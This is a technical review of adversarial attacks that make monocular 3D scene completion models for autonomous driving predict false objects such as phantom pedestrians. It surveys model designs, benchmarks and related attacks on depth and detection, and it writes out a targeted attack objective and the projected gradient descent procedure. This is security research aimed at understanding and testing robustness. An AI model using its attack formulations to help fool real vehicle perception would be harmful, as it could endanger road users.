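# False-object attacks on monocular 3D scene completion for autonomous driving, and the defences tested against them

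## What scene completion predicts and what counts as an attack on it

Monocular 3D scene completion is the task of predicting the full 3D scene in front of a camera from a single image, including space the camera cannot see. Researchers study it mainly for autonomous driving and robotics, where planning software needs data on which space is free and what fills the rest. They also call it semantic scene completion, because the model gives each filled part of the scene a class such as road, car or person. Predicting much the same output from several cameras is usually called occupancy prediction.

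A false-object attack on a scene completion model is a deliberate change to the image or the scene that makes the model predict an object that does not exist. Suppose a car approaches a van parked at the kerb, with nobody behind it. The model marks a small column of space behind the van as occupied and labels it "person". Nothing in the image contradicts this prediction, because the van blocks the camera's view. An ordinary mistake could produce the same output, and current models make many mistakes. Showing that an attack caused the output therefore requires knowing what the model predicts when nobody interferes.

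### The output grid

The two standard outdoor benchmarks, SemanticKITTI and SSCBench-KITTI-360, pair camera images with scans from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Both use a grid that extends 51.2 m ahead of the car, 25.6 m to either side and 6.4 m vertically. The grid is made up of cubic cells, or voxels, with 0.2 m edges. It has 256 × 256 × 32 voxels, a little over two million. The model assigns each voxel one label, either "empty" or one of 18 classes on SSCBench-KITTI-360.

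The SemanticKITTI grid is over 93% empty according to *Sparsity-Aware Voxel Attention and Foreground Modulation for 3D Semantic Scene Completion* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2026), and about 95% empty according to *Generative Semantic Scene Completion* (2026). An adult who fills a column 0.6 m square and 1.8 m tall occupies 3 × 3 × 9 = 81 voxels, or about 0.004% of the grid. Adding a false pedestrian therefore means changing fewer than a hundred of the two million labels, provided that the changed labels together form a plausible shape.

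### Why the model has to guess

*VisHall3D* (Lu, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts voxels into visible ones, occluded ones that lie behind something, and out-of-view ones beyond the edges of the image. A visible voxel corresponds to particular pixels, so the image holds direct evidence about it. The image holds no direct evidence about the others, and many different scenes would produce the same picture. *VOIC* (Han, Higashita and Liu, 2025) points out that many methods reduce this difficulty by using a sequence of frames, in which the car's movement uncovers some of the hidden space. A model given only one image has no other frames to reveal that space.

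A scene completion model learns to fill in hidden regions from its training data. The correct answers in the benchmarks combine several neighbouring lidar frames, so they include surfaces that the current image does not show but that the lidar reached from another position. A model trained on these answers learns, for example, that a parked car has a far side and that a pavement usually continues behind a van. Its output for a hidden region is a guess, based on the visible surroundings, about what is normally there.

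Lu and colleagues call this guessing "hallucination" and treat it as a legitimate part of the task. Han and colleagues use "hallucinated" for unwanted responses that their design tries to suppress. The word alone therefore does not show whether a model has made an error. A model that predicts a person behind a van when the space is empty has made a false prediction, but it has not necessarily malfunctioned, because people do sometimes stand behind vans.

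### Ordinary accuracy

The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU. Count the voxels that the model correctly marks as occupied (true positives, TP), those it wrongly marks as occupied (false positives, FP) and the occupied ones it misses (false negatives, FN). Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

This version of IoU ignores class. Mean IoU (mIoU) computes the same ratio for each class and averages the results, so "person" counts as much as "road" however few voxels it has. *VoxFormer* (2023) warns that some methods raise mIoU by sacrificing IoU.

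The table gives percentages on the SSCBench-KITTI-360 test set. Xue and colleagues developed VoxSAMNet and also list scores for MonoScene, the first single-image model, and Symphonies, which has the best person score among the single-frame models they compare. The stereo figures come from *RayLift* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Input | IoU | mIoU | Car | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
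| MonoScene | single frame | 37.87 | 12.31 | 19.3 | 0.9 |
| Symphonies | single frame | 44.12 | 18.58 | 30.0 | 8.2 |
| VoxSAMNet | single frame | 47.22 | 20.21 | 29.2 | 7.0 |
| RayLift | stereo pair | 48.82 | 21.47 | 29.8 | 7.5 |

On SemanticKITTI, VoxSAMNet's person score is only 3.1. A model labelled "single frame" can still use images from two cameras. Lu and colleagues give their own model that label, but take its depth from MobileStereoNet, a network that compares images from two cameras. They say this choice follows earlier methods. An attacker who alters one camera's image may therefore not control everything that such a model receives.

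A person score of 7.0 is very low. If false positives and misses were equally common, about 13% of the voxels marked "person" would be right, but this does not mean that the other 87% are invented pedestrians, because small position errors greatly reduce the IoU of small objects. Shifting the 81-voxel pedestrian one cell backwards lowers its IoU with the true position to 50%, and shifting it three cells, or 60 cm, lowers it to zero, the same score as missing one person and inventing another. The labels are also imperfect, because combining lidar frames leaves artefacts where something was moving. In *OC-SOP*, Cao and Behnke (2025) attribute some of the weakness on moving foreground objects to the models themselves, which typically treat all classes alike and rely on local image features.

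A successful attack would barely change the benchmark scores. In a typical SemanticKITTI frame, 81 extra false voxels would lower IoU by less than 0.03 of a percentage point. According to *Generative Semantic Scene Completion*, the official scoring code counts only voxels that some lidar sweep reached, so a false pedestrian in a corner that the lidar never scanned would not lower IoU at all.

An attack study needs to count false objects both with and without the attack. Work on 3D object detectors, which output boxes around objects instead of a filled grid, shows how to do this. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! Road-Style Adversarial Creation Attack for Visual 3D Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) placed computed posters on the road and counted a success whenever a detector reported an object within a set distance of the poster. Repeating the count at the same locations without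 a poster gave 1.2–1.5% "successes" at a threshold of 2 m, which they attributed to detections of real objects nearby. *SABER* (2025) adds a second control. Its experiments compare the original scene, the scene with a plain grey cylinder in it, and the scene with an object of computed shape. The difference between the first two scenes measures the harm that any added object does by blocking the view, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the attack. Scene completion would need both controls, since even a blank cardboard box changes what a model infers about the space behind it.

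### Perturbations, patches and what the attacker needs

Most attacks on vision models start from an optimisation problem. Let x be the image and y* the output that the attacker wants, here a grid with "person" in a chosen column of voxels. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes y* as likely as possible under the model:

maximise log p(y* | x + δ), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

When ε is small, δ is a perturbation, and a human may see no difference between the two images. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (Wong, Cicek and Soatto) applies such perturbations to models that estimate the distance to the surface at each pixel. The perturbations could rescale all the predicted distances, make the output match a different scene, or alter the predicted depth of one chosen object. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues,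 2020) distinguishes targeted attacks like these from non-targeted attacks, which only make the output wrong, and from universal attacks, which use one perturbation for many images. Making a false pedestrian appear at a chosen place requires a targeted attack, which is harder than making the output wrong in any way.

A patch is visible but changes only a confined area of the image, where the pixels can take almost any value. An attacker can print a patch and leave it in the street. *Adversarial Manhole* (Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues, 2024) uses patches designed to look like manhole covers.

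In a white-box attack, the attacker solves the optimisation problem directly, which requires the model's internal parameters to calculate how each pixel affects the output. To attack a commercial vehicle this way, the attacker would first have to obtain the software or find that the manufacturer had used a public model. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without the parameters and can either send many inputs and watch the responses, or compute the pattern on a different model and hope that it works on the target too. In the most restrictive case that Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, the attacker sees only the model's final output, without probabilities.

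Attacks also differ in how the change reaches the model. A digital attack edits the image file, which on a real car means breaking into the path between camera and computer. Anyone with that access has other ways to do harm, so digital experiments are mainly useful for measuring how fragile a model is under the best conditions for the attacker. A physical attack changes the scene or the camera and needs no access to the car's software, but the pattern has to still work when printed and seen in changing light from a moving viewpoint. Attackers therefore choose the pattern with the highest total of log p(y*) across a large set of images and a range of positions on the road. Some physical attacks need neither a computed pattern nor knowledge of the model. Gupta and Passerone describe "phantom" attacks in which an electronic display shows a picture of a pedestrian or a vehicle, which can make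 a car brake, although passers-by can see the display too.

### False-object and removal attacks

A removal attack has the opposite aim, which is to make the model miss an object that is really there. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) similarly distinguishes between hiding objects, adding phantom ones and altering them. When Zhang and colleagues made a depth model place a car at 80 m instead of 20 m, they nearly removed it from the space that mattered for braking. Their result is not evidence that the same method could make the model place a car on an empty road.

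A missed vehicle can lead to a rear-end collision, while a false one can cause sudden braking or an abrupt lane change. *VoxFormer* emphasises missed obstacles because they could cause severe accidents. That priority is reasonable, but tuning a model to miss fewer objects will, other things being equal, also make it predict more false ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that removal attacks typically require physical access to the target, for instance to stick a patch on a vehicle, whereas a false object needs only a stretch of road. There are exceptions, since *SABER* degrades the detection of vehicles with objects placed near them rather than on them. A false object also has to persist across a range of distances and angles, because a driving system is likely to dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise. For the pedestrian behind the van, this is probably easier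 at first, while the camera has no view of the spot, and harder once the car draws level and the empty space comes into view.

Researchers have studied attacks that create false objects much less than attacks that hide real ones. Wang and colleagues' summary of physical attacks on camera-based 3D detectors lists five works that hide objects and only one earlier work that creates them.

### Where the evidence comes from

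As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published attack that adds false objects to the output of a camera-based scene completion or occupancy model, or hides real ones from it. Existing tests of scene completion cover ordinary performance and some accidental failures. *M²-Occ* (2026), for example, tests multi-camera occupancy models with some camera views missing. The closest attack on any kind of completion is *PointCA* (2022), which alters an incomplete 3D point cloud so that a model completes it as a different object. It leaves open whether an attacker could get the same effect through a camera image.

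Everything else, including the newest work, comes from related models, mainly depth estimators and 3D detectors. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) and *AdvMTO* (2026) both attack systems that build a bird's-eye view of the road, and *AdvMTO* specifically targets object detection.

These results apply to scene completion only by inference, and some support that inference more strongly than others. Many completion models use estimated depth to decide where image features belong in the grid, so a false depth could put a false surface there. But *RayLift* (Wang et al.) notes that the later stages of such a model can absorb part of a depth error, and nobody has measured how much of a deliberate error would survive. Attacks on detectors are a closer match in one respect, because they have produced whole objects that do not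 exist. However, detectors do not fill in hidden space, such as the area behind a van, so these attacks do not test how a model completes it.

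## How one image becomes a filled 3D grid, and where it can be misled

Most camera-based scene completion models follow the sequence Han and colleagues describe. They extract features from the 2D image, project them into 3D voxels and decode the voxels into labels. Designs differ most in the projection step, known as lifting, because placing features in the grid requires distances that the image does not record.

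Four designs cover the main approaches. *MonoScene* (Cao and de Charette, 2021) copies each image feature to every voxel along its line of sight. VoxFormer (2023) uses estimated depth to choose which voxels receive image features. VisHall3D (2025) handles visible and hidden voxels in separate stages, and OC-SOP (2025) adds cues from an object detector. MonoScene and VoxFormer no longer have competitive scores, but later models still use parts of them. OC-SOP, for example, keeps MonoScene's overall layout. VoxSAMNet (Xue et al., 2026) bases its completion stage on VisHall3D's.

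| Model | How image features get a distance | Source of depth in the main tests | What fills the hidden voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoScene | Every voxel on a line of sight gets the same features | None | A 3D network that processes the whole grid |
| VoxFormer | Only voxels near estimated surfaces read the image | Two cameras | Voxels that exchange features with one another |
| VisHall3D | Each voxel's distance from the estimated surface is part of the input | Two cameras | A second network that starts from the visible voxels |
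| OC-SOP | Features spread along the line of sight in proportion to depth probabilities | The same single image | A 3D network that also receives detected boxes |

An attack could enter through the image features, the estimated depth, the detector's boxes, the completion network's learned priors or the final choice of class. The designers tested all four models only on ordinary images, so their response to a corrupted image can only be inferred. The closest measurements are ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component and compare the scores. An ablation shows how much a model depends on a component, but not how that component behaves when an attacker manipulates it.

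### Image features

The first stage turns the image into a coarse grid of features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the pattern around each location. VoxFormer crops the image to 1220 × 370 pixels and passes it through ResNet-50, a standard image network. It uses features at one-sixteenth of the image's resolution, which gives about 76 × 23 locations with 128 numbers each. A pedestrian 42 pixels wide and 126 pixels tall covers roughly 3 × 8 of these locations. MonoScene uses features at four resolutions, from full size down to one-eighth.

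A perturbation or patch would first affect the image features. The attacker would try to make the features of an empty stretch of road, or of the side of a van, resemble those of a person. Each feature location summarises an area larger than its own 16 × 16 pixels, so a patch could also alter features just outside its edges. This is inference, but ordinary images can have a similar effect. Cao and Behnke show a street scene in which MonoScene predicts a vehicle where none exists, and they think light and shadow probably caused the error. Lifting the features into 3D did not correct it. This is a single example, and they inferred the cause by looking at the picture, but the false object appears to come from the image alone.

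### Why one image cannot settle the distance

The pinhole camera model relates a pixel to a position in space. Let u be the pixel's column, c the column at the centre of the image, f the focal length in pixels and Z the distance ahead of the camera. The sideways position is then

X = (u − c)Z / f,

and the same formula with rows in place of columns gives the vertical position Y. VoxFormer uses these formulas to turn a depth map into 3D points. The image supplies u, and the camera's calibration supplies c and f, but Z has to come from somewhere else.

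If a camera has f = 700 pixels, an upright shape 126 pixels tall in the image is 126 × 10 / 700 = 1.8 m high at a distance of 10 m, the height of an adult. At 20 m it is 3.6 m high, which would suit a road sign or a figure on an advertising hoarding. Confusing the two distances moves the shape by 10 m, or 50 voxels. It can also move the shape sideways. A shape 140 pixels to the right of the image centre is 2 m to the right of the camera's axis at 10 m and 4 m at 20 m, so the estimated distance could determine whether a person is placed in the road or on the pavement.

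The image alone cannot show which reading is right, because a camera records the direction light arrives from but not how far it has travelled. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number k leaves the pixel's column unchanged, because f(kX)/(kZ) = fX/Z, and the same holds for its row. An object twice as large and twice as far away therefore fills exactly the same pixels.

A model can still make a good guess at distance because it has learned what streets usually look like. Adults are rarely 3.6 m tall, and objects tend to stand on the ground. With a camera 1.65 m above a flat road, the foot of an object appears about 116 pixels below the horizon at 10 m and about 58 pixels below at 20 m. An attacker can break both patterns, since a printed figure can be any height and a figure painted on a wall need not have its feet on the road.

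The guess also depends on the camera. Doubling the focal length from 700 to 1400 pixels would double the image height of an ordinary adult at 20 m, from 63 to 126 pixels. Cao and de Charette ran MonoScene on images from cameras with wider and narrower fields of view than the one in its training data, and the predicted scenes became more distorted as the difference grew. This suggests that an attacker could also distort the predicted scene by fixing a lens over the camera, though the lens alone would not make a false person appear at a chosen spot.

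A second camera removes most of the ambiguity. If it is half a metre to the side of the first, the shape's horizontal position differs between the two images by 35 pixels at 10 m and by 17.5 pixels at 20 m. *VoxFormer* distinguishes stereo depth, which relies on the geometry of two views, from depth estimated from one image, which relies on recognising patterns. A printed picture of a distant street might mislead depth estimation from one image, but two cameras would still measure the distance to the paper. VoxFormer and VisHall3D used stereo depth for their main results, which are therefore weak evidence of how either model would handle such a picture with only one camera.

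### Lifting the features into the grid

MonoScene projects the centre of each voxel into the image, samples the features at that point and sums the samples from the four resolutions, without estimating depth. A line of sight that runs straight ahead crosses 256 layers of voxels in the output grid, and all the voxels on it receive features from the same point in the image. The lifted grid therefore contains evidence for both the adult at 10 m and the 3.6 m figure at 20 m, and a 3D network has to separate them afterwards. *NDC-Scene* (2023) criticises this method for leaving both size and depth ambiguous. *VoxFormer* points out that an empty voxel behind a car receives the car's features. Even so, the projection improves accuracy. When Cao and de Charette replaced it with a simple resizing of the image features, IoU on the SemanticKITTI validation set fell from 37.1 to 27.6 and mIoU from 11.5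 to 4.8.

If an attacker altered part of the image so that MonoScene extracted person-like features from it, those features would probably reach every voxel on the affected lines of sight, including those behind a van. The attacker would not need to fool a depth estimator. Placing the false person at a chosen distance would be harder, because the distance depends on how the 3D network combines the features with their surroundings. Cao and de Charette trained MonoScene as one continuous system, so a white-box attacker could get some help by calculating how each pixel affects the score of any chosen voxel.

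VoxFormer lifts the image in several steps:

1. A separate network estimates the depth of each pixel.
2. The pinhole formulas turn the depth map into 3D points, and every voxel that contains a point counts as occupied.
3. A correction network converts this grid into a cleaner one with cells 0.4 m wide.
4. Only the cells that the corrected grid marks as occupied, usually 10–20% of the total, sample the image features.

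Suppose a wall stands 20 m away, and an attack makes the depth network place part of it, 126 pixels tall and 42 wide, at 10 m. The pinhole formulas turn that part into a flat surface 1.8 m high and 0.6 m wide in front of the wall. If the correction network leaves the surface in place, the cells there will sample the same pixels as the real wall behind them, because they lie on the same lines of sight, and will receive the features of a wall. False depth alone would therefore tend to produce a piece of wall in the road, and a false pedestrian would need corrupted image features as well. A planner that avoids anything solid might still avoid the piece of wall.

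The correction network is the obvious obstacle to such an attack. Removing it lowered VoxFormer's IoU from 44.0 to 37.0, so it repairs much of the ordinary depth error. *VoxFormer* explains that coarser cells tolerate depth errors better, which is plausible for errors of a few tens of centimetres. But a 10 m error spans 25 of the coarse cells, and the network could reject the false surface only if its shape or position looked wrong. Nobody has tested this with a deliberate error. A white-box attacker also faces the difficulty that the corrected grid holds only yes-or-no values, so small changes in a pixel usually flip no cells. The attacker would have to attack the depth network separately or replace the yes-or-no step with a smooth approximation.

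When VoxFormer used depth estimated from one image instead of stereo depth, its IoU fell from 44.0 to 38.7 over the full grid and from 65.4 to 57.4 in the nearest 12.8 m, which gives a rough idea of how much ordinary depth errors matter. Cao and de Charette cite a root-mean-square error of 2.36 m, or almost 12 voxels, on SemanticKITTI for AdaBins, a network that estimates depth from a single image. Distant objects are the hardest, because a few pixels near the horizon determine the depth of a large area. With a focal length of 700 pixels, one voxel is 14 pixels tall at 10 m but less than 3 pixels tall at 50 m. An attacker would need to alter fewer pixels to create a distant object, but the car would also have more time to correct the mistake.

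VisHall3D uses the depth map differently. For each voxel v it compares the voxel's distance d(v) with the estimated depth D of the pixel that the voxel projects to, and it treats the voxel as visible if

d(v) < D + θ.

The tolerance θ allows for errors in the depth map. Lu and colleagues tried values from 1.5 m to 4.5 m, and 3.5 m scored best. Their model also gives each voxel a number that is 1 at the estimated surface and drops quickly towards zero on either side. The first-stage design that introduced this number raised IoU from 42.1 to 46.4, more than any later addition, which suggests the model relies heavily on the depth map.

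A false depth would change which voxels VisHall3D treats as visible. If an attack moved a wall's estimated depth from 20 m to 10 m, every voxel more than 13.5 m away on the affected lines of sight would count as hidden. The model would then have to infer the contents of the last 6.5 m of open space in front of the wall. If the attack instead moved the estimated depth of the back of a van from 10 m to 20 m, voxels up to 23.5 m away would count as visible, and the model would use the van's pixels as direct evidence about the space behind it. Even without an attack, the 3.5 m tolerance means that a person standing just behind a thin fence counts as visible. These effects follow from the formula, but whether the later stages would correct them is untested.

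OC-SOP uses one branch of its network to compute image features and another to estimate depth from the same image, giving each pixel a probability for each of a series of distances. It then spreads the pixel's features along its line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. With 70% on 20 m and 30% on 10 m, for example, both places receive features, but the nearer one receives less. Even a moderate shift in probability would move some of the features closer, so an attacker would not have to change the most likely distance. This gradual response would also suit a white-box optimiser better than VoxFormer's yes-or-no grid. Because both branches use the same image, a single perturbation could target depth and class together.

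### Detector cues

OC-SOP's detector averages the lifted 3D features over height to make a top-down map of the scene, then scores each location for how likely it is to be the centre of an object. For each of the highest-scoring locations, it predicts a box with a position, size, orientation, class and "objectness" score. A filter removes near-duplicates from the boxes that score at least 0.2, and the completion network uses the remaining boxes as extra input.

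Cao and Behnke report that the detector raised the average IoU from 3.4 to 8.0 for foreground classes, and from 1.5 to 5.8 for the "person" class. Background classes gained only about one point. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the class scores they list for the full model on the validation set are identical to its scores on the test set. Two sets of images are very unlikely to give the same scores for all 19 classes, so one set of scores is probably in the wrong place.

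The OC-SOP paper also reports that the objectness score helps correct false objects, and in the scene where MonoScene predicted a non-existent vehicle, OC-SOP did not. This is encouraging for ordinary errors, but the detector uses the same lifted features as the completion network, so it is not an independent check. An attack that made those features resemble a person would probably affect both. The threshold of 0.2 is also fairly low, since it is meant to discard weak proposals, not to confirm that an object exists.

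A false box that did pass could make the attack more effective. Corrupted features alone might produce a few scattered "person" voxels that a planner could ignore. A box would give OC-SOP the position and dimensions of a whole pedestrian, the same information that helps it complete real ones. Researchers have successfully attacked other 3D detectors, but nobody has measured how much a false box changes the completed grid. An experiment could test this by inserting false boxes directly into OC-SOP, without altering the image, and counting the voxels that appear.

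### Filling the hidden voxels

In VoxFormer, every cell that did not sample the image starts with the same learned list of numbers, plus a code for its position. The cells then exchange features, which gives hidden cells information from visible ones. Removing this exchange lowered IoU only slightly, from 44.0 to 43.7, but lowered mIoU from 12.4 to 10.7. The exchange therefore seems to matter more for identifying what fills a space than for detecting whether it is filled. It could presumably also carry a false class from a corrupted surface into nearby hidden cells.

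VisHall3D assigns this task to a second network, which takes the first network's predictions for visible voxels and outputs the entire grid. During training, Lu and colleagues disturb those predictions by replacing a voxel's value with that of a near neighbour. Training the second network to undo these shifts added about half a point to mIoU. Of the noise levels they compared, shifts of up to three voxels in depth and none sideways gave the best mIoU. A deliberate 50-voxel shift would be far outside that range. The noise only moves existing classes around, because Lu and colleagues did not want the network to generate classes that were not there. The second network can therefore learn to remove an invented pedestrian only from mistakes that the first network happens to make on the training images.

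Han and colleagues' VOIC shows the dependence on visible regions especially clearly, because it inserts the features of visible voxels into the full grid as "fixed anchors" for predicting the hidden ones. Accurate anchors improve the prediction, but a false one would probably affect the surrounding space too. VOIC has some protection against depth-map errors because it combines the features of the selected voxels with those of the whole visible region. It is unknown how well that would work against a deliberate error.

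The completion network also relies on learned patterns that do not depend on any particular visible object. MonoScene predicts voxels outside the camera's field of view, where it has no image features, with an IoU of 31.6, compared with 39.1 inside it. Much of a street is predictable from its general layout, but people are not, because they occupy only about 0.07% of the labelled voxels in SemanticKITTI and their positions vary. An attacker trying to place a false person in a hidden region would usually have to overcome the network's learned bias against predicting one there.

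Cao and de Charette also noticed that hidden voxels often receive the class of the object in front of them, so the space behind a van is often labelled as van too. To reduce this effect, they divided the image into 8 × 8 patches and trained MonoScene to predict the right mix of classes in the wedge of space behind each patch, which raised IoU and mIoU by about 0.4 points each. An attack that tries to place a person behind a van would have to overcome what remains of this tendency. The tendency might also interfere with creating a false person in open view, because the model could stretch the figure backwards along the line of sight into an implausible shape.

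Some hidden voxels have no label because no lidar scan reached them. MonoScene computes its training error only on labelled voxels, so training never penalises a wrong prediction in the unlabelled ones. These voxels might be easier for an attacker to change, although a false object there would matter only if the planner used that part of the grid.

### From scores to classes

The last layer gives each voxel a score for "empty" and for every class, and the option with the highest score becomes the label. A voxel is labelled "person" even if "person" scores only slightly higher than "empty". Unless the model also outputs a measure of uncertainty, the planner cannot distinguish a small margin from a large one.

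VoxFormer and VOIC make their predictions on a grid of 128 × 128 × 16 cells and then enlarge it to full size. Each coarse cell covers eight output voxels, so an 81-voxel pedestrian corresponds to about ten coarse cells. This suggests that an attack would succeed if it changed the features of about ten cells in the right arrangement.

Training also affects how much evidence a model needs before it predicts a person who isn't there. *VoxFormer* weights the error for each voxel by its true class, with higher weights for rare classes, so training penalises labelling a real person "empty" more than labelling empty space "person". On its own, this would encourage the model to predict people on weaker evidence, which an attacker could exploit. VoxFormer and VisHall3D also use a training objective from MonoScene that rewards precision, the share of voxels with a predicted class that really belong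 to it. This has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger for people.

False occupied voxels are common even without an attack. On the SemanticKITTI validation set, 38% of the voxels that the single-frame version of VoxFormer marked as occupied were empty, falling to 22% within the nearest 12.8 m. For MonoScene, the figure was close to half at every range. As with the low person scores, small position errors probably account for much of this. An attacker could still use these voxels, because they are already marked as occupied and only their class would need to change.

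## Attacks aimed at the completed scene itself

Searches on 4 December 2026 found no published attack on a camera-based scene completion or occupancy model. The queries combined model names (MonoScene, VoxFormer, and the multi-camera occupancy models TPVFormer and SurroundOcc) with phrases such as "object injection" and "occupancy attack". They could have missed a study that uses other terms.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. It reviews more than 500 papers on the safety of robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Its table of 29 attacks on visual perception covers image classifiers, object detectors, trackers, segmentation models and a few other targets, but no scene completion or occupancy models.

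*Adversarial Semantic Scene Completion from a Single Depth Image* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for training a completion model for indoor scenes, not an attack. The model is trained alongside two "discriminators", networks that learn to distinguish its outputs and internal features from those of real complete scenes. It improves by learning to produce outputs and features that the discriminators misclassify as real. "Adversarial" refers to this competition between networks, and nobody tampers with the input. The method rewards realistic scenes, and a street with one extra pedestrian is realistic, so there is little reason to expect the method to prevent false objects.

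*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) describes an attack on a classifier that judges how full a cargo space is, not on scene completion. In simulation, patches made empty spaces look full much more easily than they made full spaces look empty. In scene completion, hiding a real person might be easier than adding a false one, because very few of the voxels in the training data are people.

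### The attack objective

An attacker who wants a false pedestrian has to change a small part of the output and leave the rest alone. Let T be the target voxels, such as the 81 in a person-sized column behind a van, and let R be all the other voxels in the grid. For an image x, the model gives class c in voxel v the probability p_v(c | x). Let ŷ_v be the label that the model gives voxel v when nobody has altered the image. The attacker looks for an image change δ that maximises

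J(δ) = mean over v in T of log p_v(person | x + δ) + λ · mean over v in R of log p_v(ŷ_v | x + δ),

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

As before, ε limits how far any pixel value may change. The first term of J rewards a high probability of "person" in the target voxels. The second rewards keeping the original labels everywhere else, and λ sets the weight of this second term. Replacing "person" with "empty" and choosing the voxels of a real pedestrian as T turns the same formula into a removal attack.

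Because the attacker's objective uses log-probabilities, it increases most when the attack improves the voxels least likely to be labelled "person". Raising the probability of "person" from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to a voxel's log-probability, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.6. The objective therefore favours a complete figure over a few voxels with very high probabilities.

The formula uses means because R contains 2,097,071 voxels, about 26,000 times as many as T, and a plain sum would give the target almost no weight. But small side effects barely change the mean over R. If the attack created a second false pedestrian on the other side of the road, and the log-probability of the original label fell by 5 in each of its 81 voxels, the mean would fall by only 0.0002. A high value of J therefore does not guarantee that the rest of the scene is unchanged, and a study would also have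 to inspect the output grid.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to solve such a problem with full access to the model is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a small or random δ and repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇J(δ)), −ε, ε).

The gradient ∇J(δ) shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase J, and the update moves every value by a small step α in that direction. "Clip" then brings any change larger than ε back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. For example, with ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, a value of 100 can end up between 92 and 108.

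Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. VoxFormer's cropped input contains about 1.35 million colour values. If each change raised a voxel's "person" score by 0.00001, together they would raise it by about 13.5. This assumes the effects add up, which is only roughly true for very small changes, so PGD recalculates the gradient after each step.

PGD can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best one, so researchers often repeat the search from several random starting points. A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially when part of the model blocks the gradient, as VoxFormer's yes-or-no grid does.

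### The nearest tests of occupancy outputs

In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked UniAD, a driving model that plans a path from several cameras' images, with non-targeted noise generated by PGD and related methods. UniAD's occupancy module forecasts which areas of a top-down map other road users will fill, and does not produce a completed 3D grid.

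The main results are the average distances, in metres, between the planned path and the recorded path over the next three seconds. VAD is a second driving model, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. The protected versions went through adversarial training that added noise to the image and at several points inside the model.

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
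| UniAD | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, protected | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD, protected | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

Noise more than doubled UniAD's planning error. The defence removed over half of the increase but made driving somewhat worse on ordinary images. The VAD results are less convincing. The protected model did worse on unaltered images than the unprotected one did under PGD. The protected model's error also fell under PGD, so the attack was probably not aimed closely at the plan.

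Zhang and colleagues also tested whether noise computed on one model works against another, which matters to an attacker without access to the target's parameters. Noise computed on VAD raised the unprotected UniAD's error to 2.12 m, but noise computed on UniAD raised VAD's only to 0.76 m, hardly above normal. They also tried three adaptive attacks, which add noise inside the model as the training does, so an attacker who can alter only the image could not carry them out. The defence helped against all three, but least when the noise at each point targeted the nearest task.

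A planning error does not establish that a false object caused it, because the model might instead have missed a lane marking or misjudged another car's speed. Such an error is evidence that image noise can affect a large driving model's decisions, but not that it can create a false pedestrian at a chosen location.

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* describes a paint pattern meant to hide a vehicle, computed to disturb the top-down features inside a detector rather than its final scores. The pattern also reduced the accuracy of segmentation models that label cells of a top-down map as vehicle or not, including models with a different architecture. Occupancy models often build similar features, so an attack computed on a detector might affect them too. However, hiding a car whose whole surface the attacker controls is a different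 problem from making a model mark empty space as occupied.

Research on accidental errors in occupancy models has begun to test how wrong predictions affect the models that use them. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that forecast future occupancy grids from past ones. In one set of tests, it degraded the sensor data with effects such as fog, darkness and missing cameras, then passed the resulting predictions to the forecasting models. In another, it edited correct grids directly. Both kinds of error substantially affected the five models, and a model's accuracy on clean data was a poor guide to how well it would cope.

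The direct edits change the labels of occupied voxels, hollow out objects, delete parts of the scene, or shift or mirror it. None of them adds an object to free space. Adding one, such as a false pedestrian, would be simple and would show whether it persists in the forecast after the image returns to normal. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark already suits this test because it separates errors in the current grid from errors only in earlier grids.

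### PointCA: changing what a partial shape becomes

*PointCA* is the only direct attack we found on any kind of completion model. It targets models that take a partial point cloud, the 3D points a sensor records from one side of an object, and predict the points on the whole object. The attack moves the input points slightly so that the model completes, for example, part of a chair as a different piece of furniture.

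The basic version assumes that the attacker knows the complete target shape Y. It looks for small movements δ of the input points P that minimise

D(f(P + δ), Y),

where f is the completion model and D is the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the points in each cloud are from the nearest points in the other. A second version needs only a partial scan of the target object. It makes the model's internal features for the altered input resemble its features for that scan. Both versions repeat the same kind of step as PGD, but with a separate limit for each point. Points in sparse areas may move further than those in dense areas, where a displaced point would stand out.

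The experiments covered four completion models and ten object classes from ModelNet10, a collection of computer-made shapes. Each partial shape was paired with the five objects in each of the other nine classes that were closest in shape to the original, giving 9,000 source-target pairs. Choosing similar targets made the task easier than changing one arbitrary object into another.

The measure of success was the distance between the attacked output and the target, divided by the distance that remains when the model completes a genuine partial scan of the target. A ratio of 1 means that the attacked input works about as well as a real scan. The basic attack's average ratios were between 1.4 and 1.9 at the larger of two movement limits, compared with 4.4 to 4.9 for random noise. The ratio was below 1 in about 30% of attacks on one model, PCN, and 15% of attacks on another, RFA.

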